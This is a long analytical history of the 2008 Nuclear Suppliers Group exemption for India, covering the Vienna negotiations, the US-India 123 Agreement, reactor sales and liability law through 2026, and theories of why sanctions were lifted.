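Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland opened the Vienna meeting on 21 August with a joint statement. Siddharth Varadarajan, who covered the talks for The Hindu, published the full text in *NSG statement by the 'Gang of Six'* (2008). The six recognised India's need for energy and said they wanted an exemption that also met their non-proliferation aims. They drew all their main amendments from ideas already in Security Council resolutions, members' own laws or existing supply agreements.

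Bidwai (2008), in *US Arm Twisting Wins India a Nuclear Waiver*, lists their three conditions:

- a periodic review of whether India was keeping its promises;
- no sales of enrichment or reprocessing technology;
- an end to nuclear trade if India tested again.

On testing, the six asked the group to adopt the Americans' own rule from the Hyde Act. They did not ask India to disarm. Phil Goff, New Zealand's disarmament minister, said his country had deliberately left India's membership of the NPT and the test ban treaty out of its proposals, according to Scoop's *US-India civil nuclear agreement* (2008).

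Goff counted about 50 proposed amendments. According to Inter Press Service, they came from at least 15 to 20 governments, and by one report from almost half the members. Canada and Japan were reportedly open to changes too. After the first day, one participant told reporters the meeting had been "absolutely inconclusive" (Trend).

*Conditions mooted for Indian nuclear waiver* (Varadarajan, 2008) reports diplomats' accounts of the disagreements. Some governments wanted trade to stop immediately after a nuclear test, while others wanted a clearer procedure for consulting first. They also disagreed about whether the group should review India's conduct or each government should judge it for itself. Several members wanted to leave enrichment and reprocessing technology out of the waiver until the group had settled whether to tighten its rules on that technology for all buyers, which it had argued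 about for years.

The meeting ended on 22 August without a decision. The group said only that members had "exchanged views in a constructive manner", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S.-Indian Nuclear Deal Reaches NSG Brink*. India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, said India could not accept "prescriptive conditionalities".

On 31 August the Americans and Indians produced a revised draft with two additions. Members would tell each other about their nuclear cooperation with India, and any member could call for consultations if "circumstances" required it. In *Revised U.S. Proposal for India-Specific Exemption from Nuclear Suppliers Group Is Inadequate*, Kimball (2008) called both changes cosmetic, since the existing guidelines already allowed a special meeting after a nuclear test. He thought a decision that week was highly unlikely.

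### 4 and 5 September: Mukherjee's statement

The second meeting began badly for India. Two days earlier, Howard Berman had released the State Department's answers on cutting off nuclear trade with India after a nuclear test. On the morning of 4 September, New Zealand and Ireland asked why the NSG should settle for anything else. That night the Americans gave the Indian delegation such a gloomy account that one senior official talked of rejecting the terms, according to *Thirty words that saved the day* (Varadarajan, 2008).

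The German foreign ministry had been suggesting for at least a month that India put its non-proliferation policies in a public statement. India was wary of anything that looked like a condition, but it sent the members a statement on 5 September. In *Statement by External Affairs Minister of India Shri Pranab Mukherjee* (Mukherjee, 2008), India said it remained committed to "a voluntary, unilateral moratorium on nuclear testing". It also repeated its policy of not using nuclear weapons first, promised not to spread enrichment or reprocessing technology, and offered to supply thorium fuel to other countries.

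The statement contained little that was new, and Jeffrey Lewis, an American arms control scholar, described it as "not much beyond the standard boilerplate" (Lewis (2008), *India Gets NSG Waiver*). But one European diplomat called its circulation the turning point, and the State Department said it had given the talks "positive momentum" (Rediff (2008), *'India's statement has given a positive momentum'*).

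The six still wanted a firm link between the waiver and India's promises. India, Russia and France refused an automatic end to trade after a nuclear test. Russia and France did not want a committee to make that decision for them. Norway, the Netherlands and others then suggested mentioning Mukherjee's statement at the start of the paragraph that permitted trade, and India accepted after some hesitation.

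Small committees spent the rest of Friday on the other disputed passages. Before the members agreed to any new wording, the Americans took it to the Indian officials, who accepted, changed or rejected it, even though India was not a member and had no vote. This went on until nearly 11:30 at night, according to Varadarajan's *NSG waiver enables member states to provide India full civil nuclear cooperation*.

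### China asks for time

The Netherlands and Norway dropped their objections on Friday, and Switzerland had agreed by one in the morning. When the meeting ended soon afterwards, Austria, Ireland, New Zealand, Japan and China had still not agreed.

China had let the six lead the opposition. *Why China did what it did at NSG* (Varadarajan, 2008) includes several diplomats' accounts of China's conduct. A diplomat from one of the six said the Chinese had quietly supported the group's proposals and then offered many small amendments of their own, apparently to cause delay. Even the six opposed one amendment, which might have let "other States", meaning Pakistan, seek a similar waiver.

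Late on Friday the Chinese delegates began asking for an adjournment, saying they needed instructions from Beijing. Around midnight the two senior Chinese diplomats left the main room, leaving a junior colleague behind. Other delegates doubted that the Chinese were waiting for instructions, because when the talks broke up at two in the morning it was already eight in Beijing.

George W. Bush then reportedly telephoned the Chinese president, Hu Jintao. Condoleezza Rice, the American secretary of state, also called China's foreign minister early on Saturday to urge him not to block the deal, according to officials cited in *Atomic Club Votes to End Restrictions on India* (Sengupta and Mazzetti, 2008). India made its own formal request to the Chinese ambassador in Delhi. China agreed that morning, after Japan but before the last three countries, and told India directly instead of going through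 the Americans. Nobody has published what Bush said to Hu, so the call's effect is unclear.

Srivastava (2008), in *NSG Waiver for India*, reports that the Chinese delegation stayed away from the final session, which would not have counted as an objection. But Varadarajan and Kimball both list China among the countries that made statements when the group adopted the waiver, so at least one Chinese diplomat was probably there. Srivastava may have been referring to the delegation's departure the previous night.

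Yang Jiechi, the Chinese foreign minister, said on 9 September that he was "shocked" by reports that China had obstructed the decision, and that China's policy had been "set from a long time". China's late agreement makes this hard to believe. Some diplomats thought China had hoped that delay would make India walk away, while others thought it was mainly annoyed that the Americans had not consulted it earlier. China could have blocked the waiver alone but didn't, so it would probably have welcomed a failure only if other countries took the blame.

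### What the members adopted

The members reached consensus at 11:56 on the morning of 6 September. One diplomat told Reuters that there was "complete silence" and no applause.

The waiver, which the IAEA published as *INFCIRC/734 (Corrected)*, lets members sell India reactors, fuel and other nuclear goods for peaceful use in facilities under safeguards. It also covers goods with both nuclear and ordinary uses. Members must tell each other at every plenary meeting which nuclear sales they have approved. The waiver cites essentially the same commitments Singh made in July 2005, including the testing moratorium.

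| | Draft of March 2006 | Draft of August 2008 | Text of 6 September 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| India's promises | Each exporter must be satisfied that India still keeps them | Members allow trade "in view of" them | Members allow trade "based on" them, "as reiterated by India on September 5" |
| Full-scope safeguards | Members keep striving for them | No mention | No mention |
| If a member sees a problem | It may not sell unless satisfied | Members consult through regular channels | Members must meet, then act under the existing guidelines |
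| Enrichment and reprocessing technology | Existing guidelines apply | Existing guidelines apply | Existing guidelines apply, with the call for restraint cited by number |

The group also reduced India's role in future rule changes. Its chair would consult India, but India would not take part in the decisions.

The waiver has no clause that automatically ends trade if India conducts a nuclear test. Members would instead meet under paragraph 16 of the guidelines and decide by consensus whether to stop supplies. The consensus rule, which had threatened the waiver, would then protect India, because one friendly exporter could block a joint cut-off, as the Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India* observed. Each government could still stop its own sales.

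### Rival readings

Several governments tried to supply the missing clause in their own statements. New Zealand said it expected an Indian test to make the exemption "null and void". Japan said that, in that case, "the logical consequence is to terminate trade", according to Kimball (2008), and most of the other statements made the same point. Germany also expected India to take further steps, including ending production of fissile material for weapons. Ten days later, the Japan Atomic Energy Commission's *On the Adoption of the “Statement on Civil Nuclear Cooperation with India”* (2008) recorded the commission's understanding that the group had decided "on condition that India would keep these commitments".

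Mukherjee called the decision a "clean waiver" (Indian Embassy). Indian officials argued that its reference to his statement created no new commitment, and they thought the words "without prejudice to national positions thereon" weakened the link between India's promises and the trade. Argentina and Brazil had asked for that phrase to protect their own access to enrichment and reprocessing technology. On 20 October, Mukherjee told the Indian parliament that the government had ensured its "strategic programme", the official term for nuclear weapons work, was not affected (Mukherjee 2008, *Suo-Motu Statement by Mr. Pranab Mukherjee, Minister of External Affairs*).

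India has the stronger legal argument. The six had asked for automatic termination and failed to get it, and a government cannot restore a rejected clause in a later speech. But the speeches are good evidence of how those governments would themselves act. Even Kimball, who called the waiver a "nonproliferation disaster", expected members to stop trading with India if it tested. Lewis feared that India thought it had softened the consequences of a test while other members thought it had made a political promise not to test, and he wrote that one side must be wrong.

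India later relied on the link it had played down between its own commitments and the exemption. When the NSG banned sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology to countries outside the NPT, Mukherjee's successor, S.M. Krishna, protested that the 2008 exemption had involved "reciprocal commitments", according to The Hindu.

### Pressure and persuasion

Kimball told Bidwai that Bush and his team seemed to have used "nasty threats" and intimidation. He was inferring this from the outcome, but some participants also described pressure. A diplomat from a European country that had wanted stricter terms told Varadarajan that his government had joined the consensus "very reluctantly", and that it and several others had been "leaned on at the highest levels". Rice made at least two dozen calls in two days while travelling in North Africa. A senior Indian official said that none of the holdouts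 wanted to be "the last man standing".

Governments gave other reasons in public. Goff said India's statement had met New Zealand's concerns "to a significant degree" (Scoop's *Nuclear Suppliers Group approves Indian exemption* (2008)). The Dutch foreign minister told parliament that the deal would help meet India's energy needs and draw it into the non-proliferation system (Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Brief van de minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2008)). A senior Japanese official cited climate change and the IAEA's favourable view of the inspections (Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Prime Minister defends approval of U.S.-India nuclear pact*).

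The reluctant European diplomat also said his government had agreed mainly because of assurances that no member currently intended to sell India enrichment or reprocessing equipment, and that members would consider India's record before approving any sale. The Washington Post later reported a private understanding not to sell such technology in the "foreseeable future" (Rediff's *Behind-the-scene truth of NSG waiver* (2008)).

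Governments that give way under pressure have a reason to say they were persuaded. Mukherjee's statement mostly repeated existing policy, so it is very unlikely to have changed anyone's opinion of India, but it gave the holdouts something to show their critics at home. The assurances on technology were a more substantial gain. On testing, the six gained only a requirement that governments meet. Pressure is the most likely reason that the last governments agreed overnight. Less pressure was needed because the six had accepted from the start that India should get some exemption, and few governments would want to offend both Washington and Delhi over the wording.

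Squassoni (2008) thought in *Missed Opportunity* that approval was close to inevitable, because the United States, France and Russia all expected to gain from it, but that the terms could have been different. Bush and Singh both wanted a decision before they left office. That deadline should have helped the holdouts, because they could have asked for a third meeting and left Bush almost no time to get the agreement through Congress. Kimball blamed the German chair for not adjourning on Friday night.

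### Congress approves the agreement

Bush sent the 123 Agreement to Congress on 10 September. The Hyde Act required 30 days of continuous session before a vote, and Congress planned to leave on 26 September to campaign for the November elections. In August, Berman had warned Rice that a faster timetable would be "impossible" if the NSG waiver lacked the Hyde Act's conditions.

The waiver did lack them, but Berman agreed to a quick vote. In return, Rice promised that the administration's "highest priority" would be an NSG ban on enrichment and reprocessing sales to countries outside the NPT. By then, delay also put American companies at a commercial disadvantage, because they still needed Congress to approve the deal, while the NSG's rules no longer held back French and Russian companies. India signed a nuclear agreement with France on 30 September.

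The House approved the 123 Agreement on 27 September by 298 votes to 117, after less than an hour of debate. Opposition had grown since July 2006, when only 68 members voted against the first bill. Some senators held up the vote in their chamber until the Democratic leader, Harry Reid, threatened to call everyone back later in the month.

On 1 October the Senate rejected an amendment declaring it American policy to end nuclear trade if India tested again. Its opponents said existing law made the amendment unnecessary. One of them, Richard Lugar, said that "if India resumes testing, the 123 agreement is over". The Senate then approved the agreement by 86 votes to 13. Rice and Mukherjee signed it on 10 October, and it took effect on 6 December 2008.

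## 2008 to 2026: reactor sales, uranium and other states' demands for equal treatment

After the waiver and the 123 Agreement took effect, India soon got the uranium it lacked, but reactors have come much more slowly. By September 2026, eighteen years after the waiver, India had not started any foreign reactor ordered since then, and American companies had not sold it any reactors.

### The fuel arrived

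France signed its nuclear agreement with India the day before the US Senate voted on the 123 Agreement. Russia followed in December 2008, and Kazakhstan's state uranium company in January 2009. Canada, which had ended its nuclear partnership with India over the 1974 test, signed a new agreement in June 2010. Australia had long refused to sell uranium to countries outside the NPT, but in 2014 it agreed to sell it to India.

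Japan held out until November 2016 before signing a nuclear cooperation agreement with India. It attached a note recording its view that it could end cooperation if India conducted another nuclear test, much as it had told the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) in 2008. The agreement mattered to other exporters because Japanese companies make large components for American and French reactors.

Imported fuel raised output almost immediately. In the year to March 2009, India's reactors generated 50 percent of what they could have produced at full power. Three years later they reached 79 percent, and total output had more than doubled, from 14.9 to 32.5 terawatt-hours. India also started new reactors and expanded its mining in those years, so imports don't explain the whole increase. By April 2026 India was importing fuel for 16 of its reactors.

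India made much less progress on new capacity. It had about 4 gigawatts in 2007 and aimed for 20 by 2020. In September 2026 it had 24 reactors with a total capacity of 8.78 gigawatts, according to IANS's *India, France double down on power sector cooperation* (2026), and the government's target had become 100 gigawatts by 2047.

Little of the growth in India's nuclear capacity since 2007 depended on permission to import reactors. Two Russian units at Kudankulam added 2 gigawatts, but the Soviet Union had agreed to build them in 1988, before the NSG required full-scope safeguards. Indian engineers built the rest to their own designs.

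| Supplier and site | Capacity (megawatts) | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Russia, Kudankulam 1 and 2 | 2,000 | Started in 2013 and 2016 under the 1988 agreement |
| Russia, Kudankulam 3 to 6 | 4,000 | Under construction |
| France, Jaitapur | 9,900 | Proposed |
| United States, Kovvada | about 6,900 | Proposed |

Apart from fuel, the four unfinished Russian reactors are the main result of the waiver so far. They make up more than half of the 7.5 gigawatts India has under construction. Hindustan Times' *Russia's Rosatom offers advanced reactors to support India's 100 GW nuclear goal* (2026) reports that Russia's state nuclear company has offered India more reactors, both large and small modular ones.

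### Who pays for a faulty valve

The Arms Control Association points out that Bush administration officials used the prospect of reactor sales to argue for the deal. In September 2008 India told the administration that it intended to buy at least 10,000 megawatts of American reactors, but the only American-built power reactors in India are still the two at Tarapur, which opened in 1969.

American companies mainly blamed the Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage Act, which India's parliament passed in August 2010. Suppose a faulty valve from an American company lets radiation escape from a power station. Under the usual international rules, victims claim compensation only from the station's operator, which must pay even if it did nothing wrong. The operator can recover the money from the supplier only if their contract allows it or someone caused the damage deliberately. Victims therefore don't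 have to work out which of several hundred suppliers was at fault, and the suppliers don't each have to insure against a nuclear accident.

The Indian law also made the operator pay first, but it then let the operator claim against the supplier if defective equipment or poor service had caused the accident, even if their contract said nothing about it. The law capped the operator's liability at 15 billion rupees, then about $320 million, which is far less than the price of a large reactor. Suppliers worried more about another section, which preserved claims under other Indian laws, because victims might have used it to sue them directly, without a cap.

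The 1984 Bhopal disaster gave Indian legislators a strong reason to want suppliers to pay for accidents. A gas leak at a pesticide plant run by the Indian subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide killed thousands of people. In June 2010, while parliament was considering the nuclear bill, an Indian court sentenced seven former managers to only two years in prison. Many Indians felt that a foreign company had escaped responsibility and did not want another to do so. The BJP, then in opposition, pressed for the clause on suppliers.

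Later governments tried to reassure suppliers without changing the law. In 2011 India issued rules limiting how much an operator could recover from suppliers and for how long. In January 2015 Barack Obama and Narendra Modi, the BJP prime minister, announced an understanding based on a new Indian insurance pool and a legal opinion that victims could not sue suppliers under the Act. General Electric's chief executive said later that year that the company would not take the risk.

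The liability law can't be the whole explanation, because it applied to Russian and French suppliers too. Russia argued about it for years and then went ahead at Kudankulam, where it already had a site and a working design. The French project at Jaitapur stalled over price and local opposition as well as liability. Westinghouse, the most likely American supplier, gave up a site in Gujarat after farmers protested, moved its plans to Kovvada on the east coast, and filed for bankruptcy in March 2017 after huge cost overruns on its reactors in the United States. Two of those reactors, in Georgia, eventually cost a combined total of more than $30 billion. India might have hesitated at that price even if its liability law had favored suppliers.

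### The SHANTI Act

In December 2025 Modi's government repealed the liability law that his party had helped to shape. The SHANTI Act (Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India) replaced both that law and the Atomic Energy Act of 1962, which had kept nuclear power in state hands. The new act opened the industry to private companies.

Under the new law, an operator can recover money from a supplier only if their contract provides for it or someone meant to cause the damage. This is close to the international rule American companies had wanted since 2010. A buyer can still insist on supplier liability in a contract, but the supplier can refuse to sell on those terms.

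On 14 August 2026, the government published draft rules for implementing the Act. According to World Nuclear News' *India begins public consultation on SHANTI Bill rules* (2026), one licence would cover building, owning, operating and dismantling a reactor. A foreign design would need approval from its home country's regulator and would already have to be in operation somewhere. Westinghouse's large reactor, the AP1000, runs in the United States and China, so it should qualify. American companies hoping to sell India a new type of small reactor would first have to get one running elsewhere.

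Operators would also need insurance or other financial security, and a group of experts would review their liability limits every five years (The Pioneer, *DAE mandates insurance cover for nuclear operators*, 2026). A review could raise those limits but would not by itself restore the old claim against suppliers.

So far the new law has led to talks but no American sale. The government told parliament in July that it had granted no private licences and would consider applications only once the rules were final (Webindia123's *Govt informs Parliament no private nuclear licences granted* (2026)). The same month, a private Indian group led by Naveen Jindal was discussing reactors with Westinghouse and EDF, the French state power company. The Pioneer's *Naveen Jindal Group in nuclear talks with US, French firms* (2026) reports that the group planned about 18 gigawatts, twice India's current nuclear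 capacity, but had not chosen a technology or sites.

American vendors spent August preparing joint comments on the draft rules, including on licensing and liability, according to The New Indian Express' *US nuclear industry set to make detailed submissions to India* (2026). The rules were still in draft in late September, when IANS reported that Indian officials had briefed EDF on them. The repeal has removed the vendors' main legal complaint, so the next few years should show how much of the delay was about price.

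### Off the Entity List

In its last week in office, in January 2025, the Biden administration removed three Indian organisations from the Entity List. They were the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre near Mumbai, the Indira Gandhi Centre for Atomic Research at Kalpakkam and the mining company Indian Rare Earths. American officials said this would make joint energy research easier. Exporters still need licences for goods with specific nuclear uses.

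Washington removed the Bhabha centre from the list because relations with India had changed. The centre still makes plutonium for weapons in its Dhruva reactor, and its scientists helped design the devices India tested, so it would have belonged even on the narrower list that Congress wanted in 1999.

### Still outside the suppliers' group

India also wanted to join the NSG. Under the 2008 waiver it could buy from the group's members, but it had no say in their rules and could not stop them from tightening those rules later. As a member, it could block rule changes and any decision to admit Pakistan.

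Obama endorsed India's membership in the Nuclear Suppliers Group in November 2010. India applied in May 2016, and Pakistan applied a week later. When the group met in Seoul that June, China objected that India had not signed the NPT. During the meeting, Modi appealed to the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, at a summit in Tashkent, but the group did not admit India.

China's legal argument was weaker than its diplomats suggested, because the group treats NPT membership as a factor to consider when admitting a country, not an absolute requirement. Indian officials also pointed out that France had helped found the group while outside the treaty. China answered that members should agree on criteria for all countries outside the NPT before considering individual applications, which would put Pakistan's case beside India's.

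In December 2016 Rafael Grossi, an Argentine diplomat who had chaired the group and now heads the IAEA, circulated a possible compromise. Under it, a country outside the NPT would make commitments on safeguards and testing and agree not to block another such country later. Members did not adopt it.

China gave way overnight on India's waiver in 2008, but in 2016 it held firm against India's membership of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Several other members had doubts, reportedly including Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, but China no longer seemed to mind being blamed for blocking India. It was also much stronger by then, and it had more to lose. The waiver only let other countries trade with India, while membership would have given India a permanent power to block the group's decisions.

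India did get into three similar groups. It joined the Missile Technology Control Regime in June 2016, the Wassenaar Arrangement on conventional arms and sensitive goods in December 2017, and the Australia Group on chemical and biological materials in January 2018. All three admit members by consensus, and China belongs to none of them. In September 2026 the NSG had 48 members, the same number as when India applied, and India was not one of them.

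### China's reactors for Pakistan

Critics warned in 2005 that an exception for India would encourage China to make its own. China has built four power reactors in Pakistan under deals announced after the waiver. Two at Chashma, of about 340 megawatts each, began operating in 2016 and 2017, and two near Karachi, of about 1,100 megawatts each, in 2021 and 2022. Construction of another large unit at Chashma began at the end of 2024. Pakistan has no waiver, but it has brought four foreign reactors into operation under deals from this period, while India has brought none.

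IAEA inspectors have access to the reactors China sold to Pakistan, but Pakistan does not accept full-scope safeguards, so Nuclear Suppliers Group guidelines would normally rule the sales out. China did not ask the group for an exemption. It said the rule did not apply because a 2003 agreement with Pakistan, made before China joined the group in 2004, already covered the reactors at Chashma. The United States disagreed, saying the new reactors needed the group's approval. No member penalized China for going ahead.

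In public, Chinese officials generally cited the older agreement, not India's exemption, to justify the sales. China also had a long record of selling reactors to Pakistan. It had agreed to supply the first Chashma reactor in 1991, and it supported Pakistan as a counterweight to India for reasons unrelated to American policy.

The timing still suggests that the waiver helped. Pakistan had hoped that more reactors would be announced when the Chinese president, Hu Jintao, visited in November 2006, but none were. Pakistan's foreign minister announced the next two Chashma units in October 2008, about six weeks after the NSG exempted India. China would probably have sold Pakistan more reactors eventually, but the waiver left other governments in a poor position to object. The United States could hardly insist on full-scope safeguards as a principle after spending three years arranging an exception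 for India.

### Pakistan asks for the same

Pakistan often cited India's case openly. In high-level talks with Washington in 2010, it renewed its 2005 request for nuclear cooperation. Its diplomats argued that any exception should follow criteria open to every country outside the NPT. Israel had made a similar case to the NSG in 2007, when it circulated a list of possible criteria that it could have met.

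Neither country got an exemption. Nicholas Burns, who had negotiated the Indian deal, said that India had not spread its nuclear technology and that "we can't say that about Pakistan". In 2015 American officials reportedly explored a deal in which Pakistan would accept limits on its weapons and missiles, but no deal was reached. The Bush administration had not asked India for such limits.

Pakistan is the clearest case of a government using India as a precedent, but the precedent failed. Bush's officials had promised that India's exemption would stay unique, and so far the NSG has not granted another. But Pakistan could turn to China when Washington refused, so the refusal hurt Pakistan less than it would have hurt a country without a friendly supplier.

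### Saudi Arabia in 2026

The American and Saudi energy ministers signed a nuclear cooperation agreement in July 2026, which has revived the argument about exceptions. It is a 123 Agreement, like India's, and the U.S. Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026) presents it as the start of a decades-long, multi-billion-dollar partnership. Critics object because the United States did not insist that Saudi Arabia adopt an Additional Protocol, and because the agreement opens a route to enriching uranium there.

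The U.S.-Saudi agreement does not guarantee that Saudi Arabia can enrich uranium. According to the Arms Control Association, the two governments must first carry out a two-year study and then agree in writing. Enrichment would start at up to 5 percent uranium-235. After a further study, they could raise the limit to 20 percent, by which point a country has done most of the enrichment work needed to reach weapons grade. Donald Trump nevertheless posted that there would be no enrichment. According to a Wall Street Journal report described in *Trump Adds Conditions to U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Cooperation Deal* (Davenport, 2026), if the study comes out against enrichment, Saudi Arabia could pursue it alone or with another partner after ten years.

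The United States negotiated a special inspection agreement with Saudi Arabia in place of the Additional Protocol. IAEA inspectors could visit sites involved in cooperation with the United States at short notice, but the agreement does not appear to let them look for undeclared work elsewhere. That gap is serious because Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that Saudi Arabia would quickly build a bomb if Iran did.

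The Saudi case is legally very different from India's. Saudi Arabia belongs to the NPT, has promised not to build nuclear weapons and has accepted full-scope safeguards. The treaty does not forbid it from enriching uranium under inspection. Its agreement therefore needs no exemption from the nine conditions in American law, as India's did. The agreement takes effect after a review period unless Congress passes a resolution against it, and Trump could veto that resolution.

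American officials have defended the Saudi agreement mainly on commercial and strategic grounds. Menton (2026), in *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*, writes that supporters expect it to win business for American companies and keep Chinese and Russian ones out. Neither Menton nor Davenport's account of the signing mentions India, but the argument about sales closely resembles the one Bush's officials made for the India deal, so Congress ought to be cautious about it.

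The US-Saudi agreement would very probably have happened without the Indian exemption. Saudi Arabia had refused for more than a decade to give up enrichment, and Joe Biden's administration had also looked for ways around that refusal. The Saudis could turn to other suppliers and had asked Russian, Chinese, French and South Korean companies to bid for their first two reactors. Iran was another motive for the agreement. The Atlantic Council's *With a Saudi deal, the US begins 'Plan C' for nonproliferation* notes that Iran has attacked nearly every country in the region this year, and expects many of those countries' leaders to consider a nuclear deterrent.

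More recent agreements have done more than India's to create pressure for equal treatment. The United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment and reprocessing in its 2009 agreement with the United States, but the agreement lets it ask to revise the terms if a neighbour gets better ones. In November 2025 Trump dropped American opposition to enrichment in South Korea. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Saudi Nuclear Deal Would Set a Dangerous New Proliferation Precedent* asks whether the Emiratis will now want a similar relaxation, and which country will come next.

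The Saudi case has one indirect link to India. In 2011 the NSG adopted the tighter rules on enrichment and reprocessing technology that Condoleezza Rice had promised Congress she would seek. The rules normally require the buyer to have an Additional Protocol, but they allow other suitable safeguards arrangements until it has one, so American officials might argue that the Saudi inspection agreement is enough. If the United States sends enrichment technology to Saudi Arabia on those terms, it will weaken rules that it pushed for partly to limit the damage from the Indian deal.

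Trump has also said the agreement depends on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel, although the text contains no such condition. *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), from AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, predicts that the agreement will come into force in December 2026. But the Democrats, who won both houses of Congress in November, could make it harder to carry out.

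### India's record since the waiver

Defenders of the exemption can point out that India has kept its main promises. It has not tested a nuclear weapon since May 1998. It brought a limited Additional Protocol into force and opened to inspection the reactors it had listed as civilian. It also aligned its export controls with the rules of the NSG, though it is not a member, and of the three export control groups it joined. No country has left the NPT since the waiver. North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003, is the only country to have tested a nuclear weapon since 1998.

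India's export record has some flaws. In October 2024 the United States sanctioned 19 Indian companies and individuals as part of a campaign against suppliers of Russia's war in Ukraine. But those cases mostly concerned electronics and aircraft parts, and are not evidence that India has begun to spread nuclear technology.

It is harder to say how much the deal contributed to India's restraint, which began long before the waiver. But the testing moratorium came under pressure in 2009, when K. Santhanam, a defence scientist who had helped run the 1998 tests, said publicly that the thermonuclear device had failed and that India needed to test again. The government rejected both claims.

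If India held another nuclear test, it would now risk losing the imported fuel for 16 reactors and the four reactors that Russia is building, far more trade than it had to lose in 2007.

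## Size, markets, strategic value or restraint: what explains the exemption

Exporters exempted India in 2008, so its good record since then cannot explain their decision. The reasons must be what India was like at the time, or what other governments wanted from India.

India obtained sanctions relief and later an exemption from nuclear trade restrictions, and an explanation of one may not fit the other. Between 1998 and 2001 the United States lifted the sanctions it had imposed for the May 1998 tests. This required action only by Congress and the president, and Pakistan got the same relief. In 2008 the United States and 44 other governments opened nuclear trade to India, lifting restrictions that they had imposed long before 1998. No other country has received that exemption.

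### Five explanations and three countries

Officials, lobbyists and scholars have offered five main reasons for India's treatment:

- **Resilience.** India's economy could absorb sanctions, so they could not change its policy and there was little point in keeping them.
- **Cost to the senders.** Sanctions took sales away from American farmers and companies, who pressed Congress to end them.
- **Strategic value.** American leaders wanted India as a partner against China and were willing to change nuclear rules to get it.
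- **Restraint.** India had not passed its weapons technology to other countries, so trading with it was safe and rewarded good conduct.
- **An accomplished fact.** No penalty would make India give up its weapons, so other governments gained nothing by refusing to deal with it.

Pakistan and Israel make the best comparisons, because they are the only other countries that built nuclear weapons without ever joining the NPT.

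| | India | Pakistan | Israel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests | 1974 and 1998 | 1998 | None acknowledged |
| Glenn Amendment sanctions | Imposed in May 1998 | Imposed in May 1998 | None |
| Relief from those sanctions | 1998 to 2001 | 1998 to 2001 | Not needed |
| Approach to the United States or the NSG about nuclear trade | Agreement with Bush in 2005 | Requests in 2005 and 2010 | Proposal to the NSG in 2007 |
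| NSG waiver | 2008 | None | None |

### Why sanctions rarely stop a bomb programme

In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, the political scientist Nicholas Miller (2014) argues that sanctions work mainly as a threat. In his account, leaders don't start a weapons programme if their country depends heavily on the United States and they believe it will impose sanctions. The countries that go ahead are mostly those that the United States cannot hurt much, so the sanctions it actually imposes usually fail. Miller's evidence combines statistics on countries around the world from 1950 to 2000, a new data set of American sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan.

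Miller developed the argument in a 2018 book, *Stopping the Bomb*, with detailed studies of France, Taiwan, Pakistan and Iran. He measured dependence by trade, economic and military aid, and the presence of American troops. Once a programme had begun, sanctions succeeded in only 3 of 22 cases. Matthew Fuhrmann, who reviewed the book in Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019), *Roundtable XI-9*, compares judging sanctions by these cases to judging a speed limit by counting fines, because both methods leave out those who complied to avoid the penalty.

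India began its nuclear work before the 1970s, when Congress passed the laws that made the American threat of sanctions believable. South Korea and Taiwan also started before then, but both relied on the United States for their defence and stopped under American pressure. India had no American alliance or troops, so it had less to lose.

India's history also fits the theory. When Indira Gandhi cancelled her planned test in the early 1980s, India was short of food and relied heavily on foreign aid and loans from the IMF and the World Bank. Fair reports that some analysts think she feared American reprisals, although little evidence of her reasons survives. By 1998 India had ample foreign currency, and it went ahead with testing.

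Pakistan is harder to fit into Miller's theory. It badly needed IMF money in 1998, yet it tested less than three weeks after India. One possible explanation is that Pakistan had reason to doubt the threat of sanctions, since Washington had waived earlier penalties when it needed Pakistan's help. But this explanation leads to an objection from the historian Jayita Sarkar, who asked in the roundtable how the United States could have had the consistent policy Miller describes if it repeatedly exempted countries it needed. Miller accepts that the exceptions happened, but thinks they did not show a lack of commitment to stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

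Other reviewers in Saunders and colleagues doubted that Miller could isolate the effect of American laws. The main exporters set up the Nuclear Suppliers Group in the same decade as those laws, and the NPT had come into force in 1970. Either could explain some of the decline in new weapons programmes.

Miller's theory is still the best available account of why India could test and keep its weapons. It does not explain why the United States lifted the sanctions, because a government can keep sanctioning a country that has no intention of giving way.

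### Relief for a country that could not hold out

Washington lifted sanctions on Pakistan even though they were hurting the country, whose economy came close to default. Pakistan's weakness became an argument for relief because American officials and senators feared the collapse of a country with nuclear weapons. The lifting of sanctions therefore can't be explained by their failure to hurt.

In some ways Congress was more generous to Pakistan than to India. The second Brownback amendment, in October 1999, also let the president waive two older laws that had blocked almost all American aid to Pakistan since 1990. Robert Hathaway, writing for the Arms Control Association, concludes that this left Pakistan better placed under American non-proliferation law than at any time in those nine years. Clinton had also agreed to pay Pakistan $325 million in cash and $140 million in goods for F-16s it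 had bought but never received. There were only a tenth as many Pakistani-Americans as Indian-Americans, and Pakistan had no caucus in Congress. India's size and its supporters in Congress may have helped, but a country could get relief from sanctions without either.

Losses to American exporters explain the first steps better. Congress began with credit for wheat sales. Morrow and Carriere suggest that this kind of sanction was hard to maintain because particular companies know what they lose when a government stops export credit, and they complain. When it blocks a World Bank loan, nobody knows in advance who would have won the contracts. Washington restored export credit to India within six months but held back most World Bank loans for longer. Total American losses were small, so Washington was probably responding to pressure from a few well-organised exporters, not to the cost to the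 country.

The quick relief also makes it hard to say that sanctions failed in India. Morrow and Carriere declined to judge the sanctions' effect on Indian policy because the United States had eased them too soon for a fair test. In his review of Miller's book, Andrew Coe says he thinks rewards also fail when a government expects to receive them whatever it does. He was writing about France and Pakistan, but Talbott had complained in 1998 that some Indians expected American concessions if they just waited.

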